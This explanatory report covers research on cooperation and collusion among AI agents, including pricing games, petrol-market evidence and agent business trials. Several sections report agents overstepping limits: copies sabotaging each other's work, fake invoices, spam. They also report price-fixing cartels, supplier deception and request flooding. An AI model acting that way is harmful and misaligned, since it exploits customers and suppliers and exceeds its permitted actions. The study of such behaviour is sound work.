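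The prompt gave the number of other conversations that would go unreviewed if Claude intervened. The table shows how often Claude intervened in three of the six test conversations, based on 120 decisions when that number was 30 and 60 decisions at each of the other numbers.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Claude intervened |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
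| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

Claude clearly responded to the cost in these conversations. In the other three, it intervened 80% to 100% of the time at every cost, and Cassel and colleagues left those conversations out of the table because Claude didn't respond to the cost in them. Across all six, the intervention rate at a cost of 200 is between 49% and 59%. The average effect is therefore much smaller than the table suggests, and it varies by conversation.

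Intervening also differs from cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma because Claude loses no points by doing it. It takes time away from other conversations that may also need attention, so a monitor that gave every agent equal weight could still intervene less as the number rose. The experiment shows that a stated trade-off can change how much a model helps, but it doesn't show that the model would help less to protect its own payoff.

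Other settings did involve a sacrifice. In one, an agent's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and a second agent could make progress only if the first paused or cancelled some of those jobs. Grok 4.3 was the most likely to give up places in the queue, followed by GPT-5.5. Grok was also the most likely to intervene as a monitor, but it almost never comforted a subagent (an agent working under its direction) after a hostile code review.

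| Model | Comforted its subagent | Intervened as monitor, at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 24% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 97% |

Four of the models rank in the same order in both columns, but Grok moves from last to first. A ranking based on one kind of help can therefore match the ranking on another kind for most models but not all.

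The recipient's name also affected cooperation. In a procurement task, Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a copy of GPT-5.5 labelled Opus 4.8, but 15% of the time with a copy of Opus 4.8 labelled GPT-5.5. This resembles Kundu and colleagues' finding that models cooperate more with players they believe are similar to them. However, some name effects were unstable. As a monitor, Claude intervened in 85% of conversations when the insulted agent shared Claude's name, but in 54% when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test.

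### When cooperation harms buyers

Two sellers in a market can cooperate by both charging high prices. Each then earns more than if they competed, but their customers, who are not players in the game, lose. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do it without an explicit agreement. A tendency to cooperate that benefits a research team could therefore harm a seller's customers.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a standard model of a market with two sellers of similar but not identical products. With its parameters, and a value of zero for buying nothing, a seller that charges price p while its rival charges q sells this many units:

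100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − q)/0.25)].

Suppose each unit costs the seller 1. If the sellers compete in a single round, they end up charging about 1.47 each. A company that owned both would charge about 1.92. If these are the only two prices available, one seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 33.7 | 11.8 |
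| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.6 | 22.2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the high price counts as cooperation, with g at about 0.25 and l at about 0.9. If both sellers move from the low price to the high one, together they earn about 23 more. Total sales fall from about 94 units to 73, and the customers who still buy pay about 33 more in total, so those customers alone lose more than the sellers gain.

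Reducing the market to two prices understates the gain from defecting. If a rival charges 1.92, a seller who can choose any price earns the most, 41, by charging about 1.66. With that option, the lowest δ at which the threat of permanently competitive prices can keep both sellers at 1.92 rises from about 0.20 to 0.38. A game with the right demand and costs can therefore still give a misleading threshold if it omits the most profitable defection.

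### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

In a 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had Q-learners set prices in a repeated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This resembles strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that punish defection and later forgive it. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this literature, adds that the stability of such collusion depends on when sellers set their prices and what they can observe.

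Real sellers may not be able to wait for a Q-learner to discover high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learners often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Evidence from real markets is therefore important, but researchers usually can't see the algorithms sellers use.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for such evidence in the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt the software, but not at stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

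The simulations predicted the direction of this effect and one of the conditions for it. The benefit appeared only where both stations used the software, as expected if the two programs had learned not to undercut each other. If the software had simply helped stations to set more profitable prices, a station without competitors should have benefited too.

However, the study could not show that the stations' programs were Q-learners or that they punished price cuts as Calvano's did. Even learners without memory can cooperate in cycles. The petrol data also can't validate a simulation's exact prices, because the real market has different costs, customers and software. The simulations gave regulators early warning of a risk that later appeared in the field, but not a reliable forecast of its size.

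### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices using written instructions and what they already know about markets, rather than learning pricing from scratch. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who found that sellers run by language models can reach high prices without instructions to collude. Prompt wording affects pricing too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes how two competing agents generally keep prices higher when the prompt emphasises protecting long-run profit.

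In other experiments, sellers choose how much of several products to supply instead of setting prices. *Institutional AI* describes one such experiment, in which language-model firms with memory divided the market between them without communicating directly. Each firm can then specialise in a product and face less competition. Researchers who look only for matching prices could miss this kind of cooperation.

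Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers can also end up with equal prices, but the explicit agreements in the first version are clear evidence of it.

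Anthropic also had agents play an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. From that result alone, someone might have concluded that the agents wouldn't cooperate in a market either. The two results don't contradict each other, because the games probably differed in their payoffs, length and instructions. A regulator therefore can't use a single cooperation rate to predict whether agents will compete on price.

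*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers who differ in patience and in how much they know about competitors' past prices. It predicts that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. In the earlier example, if one seller has a δ of 0.9 and the other a δ of 0.3, the second gains by undercutting even if the first never would. Experiments in which copies of one AI model play each other leave out this source of competition.

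### Cartels in a simulated vending business

The company Andon Labs runs longer simulations in which agents choose suppliers and stock as well as prices. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can negotiate with one another, so they can try to fix prices.

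Whether AI agents collude on prices varies between models, even models from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. A later Andon Labs post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in an arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

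TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke cooperative agreements with rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion among the three models over four arena games, but all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations.

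An agent can cooperate with one kind of business partner while exploiting another. The September models exploited their suppliers, but an evaluator who looked only at cooperation between competitors might consider them better behaved than Fable 5, because they did not charge their customers cartel prices.

These results show how particular models behaved when their task was to make money, but not how they respond to incentives, because Andon Labs did not compare versions in which, for example, undercutting was more or less profitable. The exact goal could also matter a great deal, and the sources describe it differently. TechRepublic says the task was to make more money than the other models, whereas Andon Labs says it was to make as much money as possible. An agent that is trying only to maximise its lead gains nothing from a price agreement that helps every competitor equally.

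### Sharing a queue or a server

One of Anthropic's experiments resembles the case of Alder and Birch, the two companies whose agents could pace their requests or flood a shared service. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly began sending requests about thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

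The sellers in the pricing game could see whether others were cooperating by reading their prices on a public list. The agents in the queue had fewer ways to coordinate. This difference may explain why only the sellers cooperated, but Anthropic did not test its effect separately. One possible solution is therefore a central forum, though its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

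Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and at first did not know about one another. Because they could not all succeed, they began to sabotage each other's work, for instance by disabling accounts or running scripts that shut down competing programs.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. In 98% of Claude Mythos 5's runs, the copies eventually agreed to a truce, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours. Agents in the successful runs often explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to intervene. A standard Prisoner's Dilemma offers only two moves, so it cannot test whether a model would do this.

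Cooperation between deployed agents can also be harmful. In a 2026 investigation of a real attack, the evaluation organisation METR found that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

### Businesses and trades with real money

Trials with real money are closer to deployment, but they rarely compare different incentives. The table summarises three of them.

| Trial | Were the incentives real? | What did researchers measure? | Did they vary the incentives? |
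|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs' businesses | Real money and customers | Revenue, spending and conduct | No |
| Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* | Real money and customers | Sales and profit | No |
| Anthropic's *Project Deal* | Real goods and money in one of four markets | Deals, prices and satisfaction | No, but they varied the model |

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 issued $12,431 in bills for work nobody had done, including invoices to strangers. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam.

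In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000 in capital, no human help and a ban on contacting potential customers uninvited, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven sales and lost about $203 per business.

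These trials measured commercial success and, in Bottleneck Labs' case, harmful conduct, but neither gave agents a clear opportunity to cooperate by giving up some of their own payoff. The ranking by profit is also hard to interpret, even with real money, because an agent that spends little can beat one that finds customers, especially over three days. The money belonged to the operator, so making a profit was still a goal described in the model's prompt.

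Other agents already run small shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in company offices, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets prices. Researchers could use such shops to study how an agent responds when demand or costs change, but they would need to change one incentive at a time to identify what caused the response.

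Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a market in which agents represent people on both sides. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated on their behalf without further human input, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

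Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals did not take effect. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. People with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair.

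The instructions mattered less than one might expect from game results. Some employees asked for friendly negotiation and others for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but the difference was no longer significant after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one sentence about maximising points made three models switch from cooperation to defection.

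This may not be a direct contradiction, for three reasons. Employees chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly sellers may have differed in what they sold. A high asking price may also be part of aggressive bargaining, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure. Finally, a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal even if they bargain hard over the price. The agents in the market had to find an agreement both sides would accept, whereas a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit a cooperator without that player's consent.
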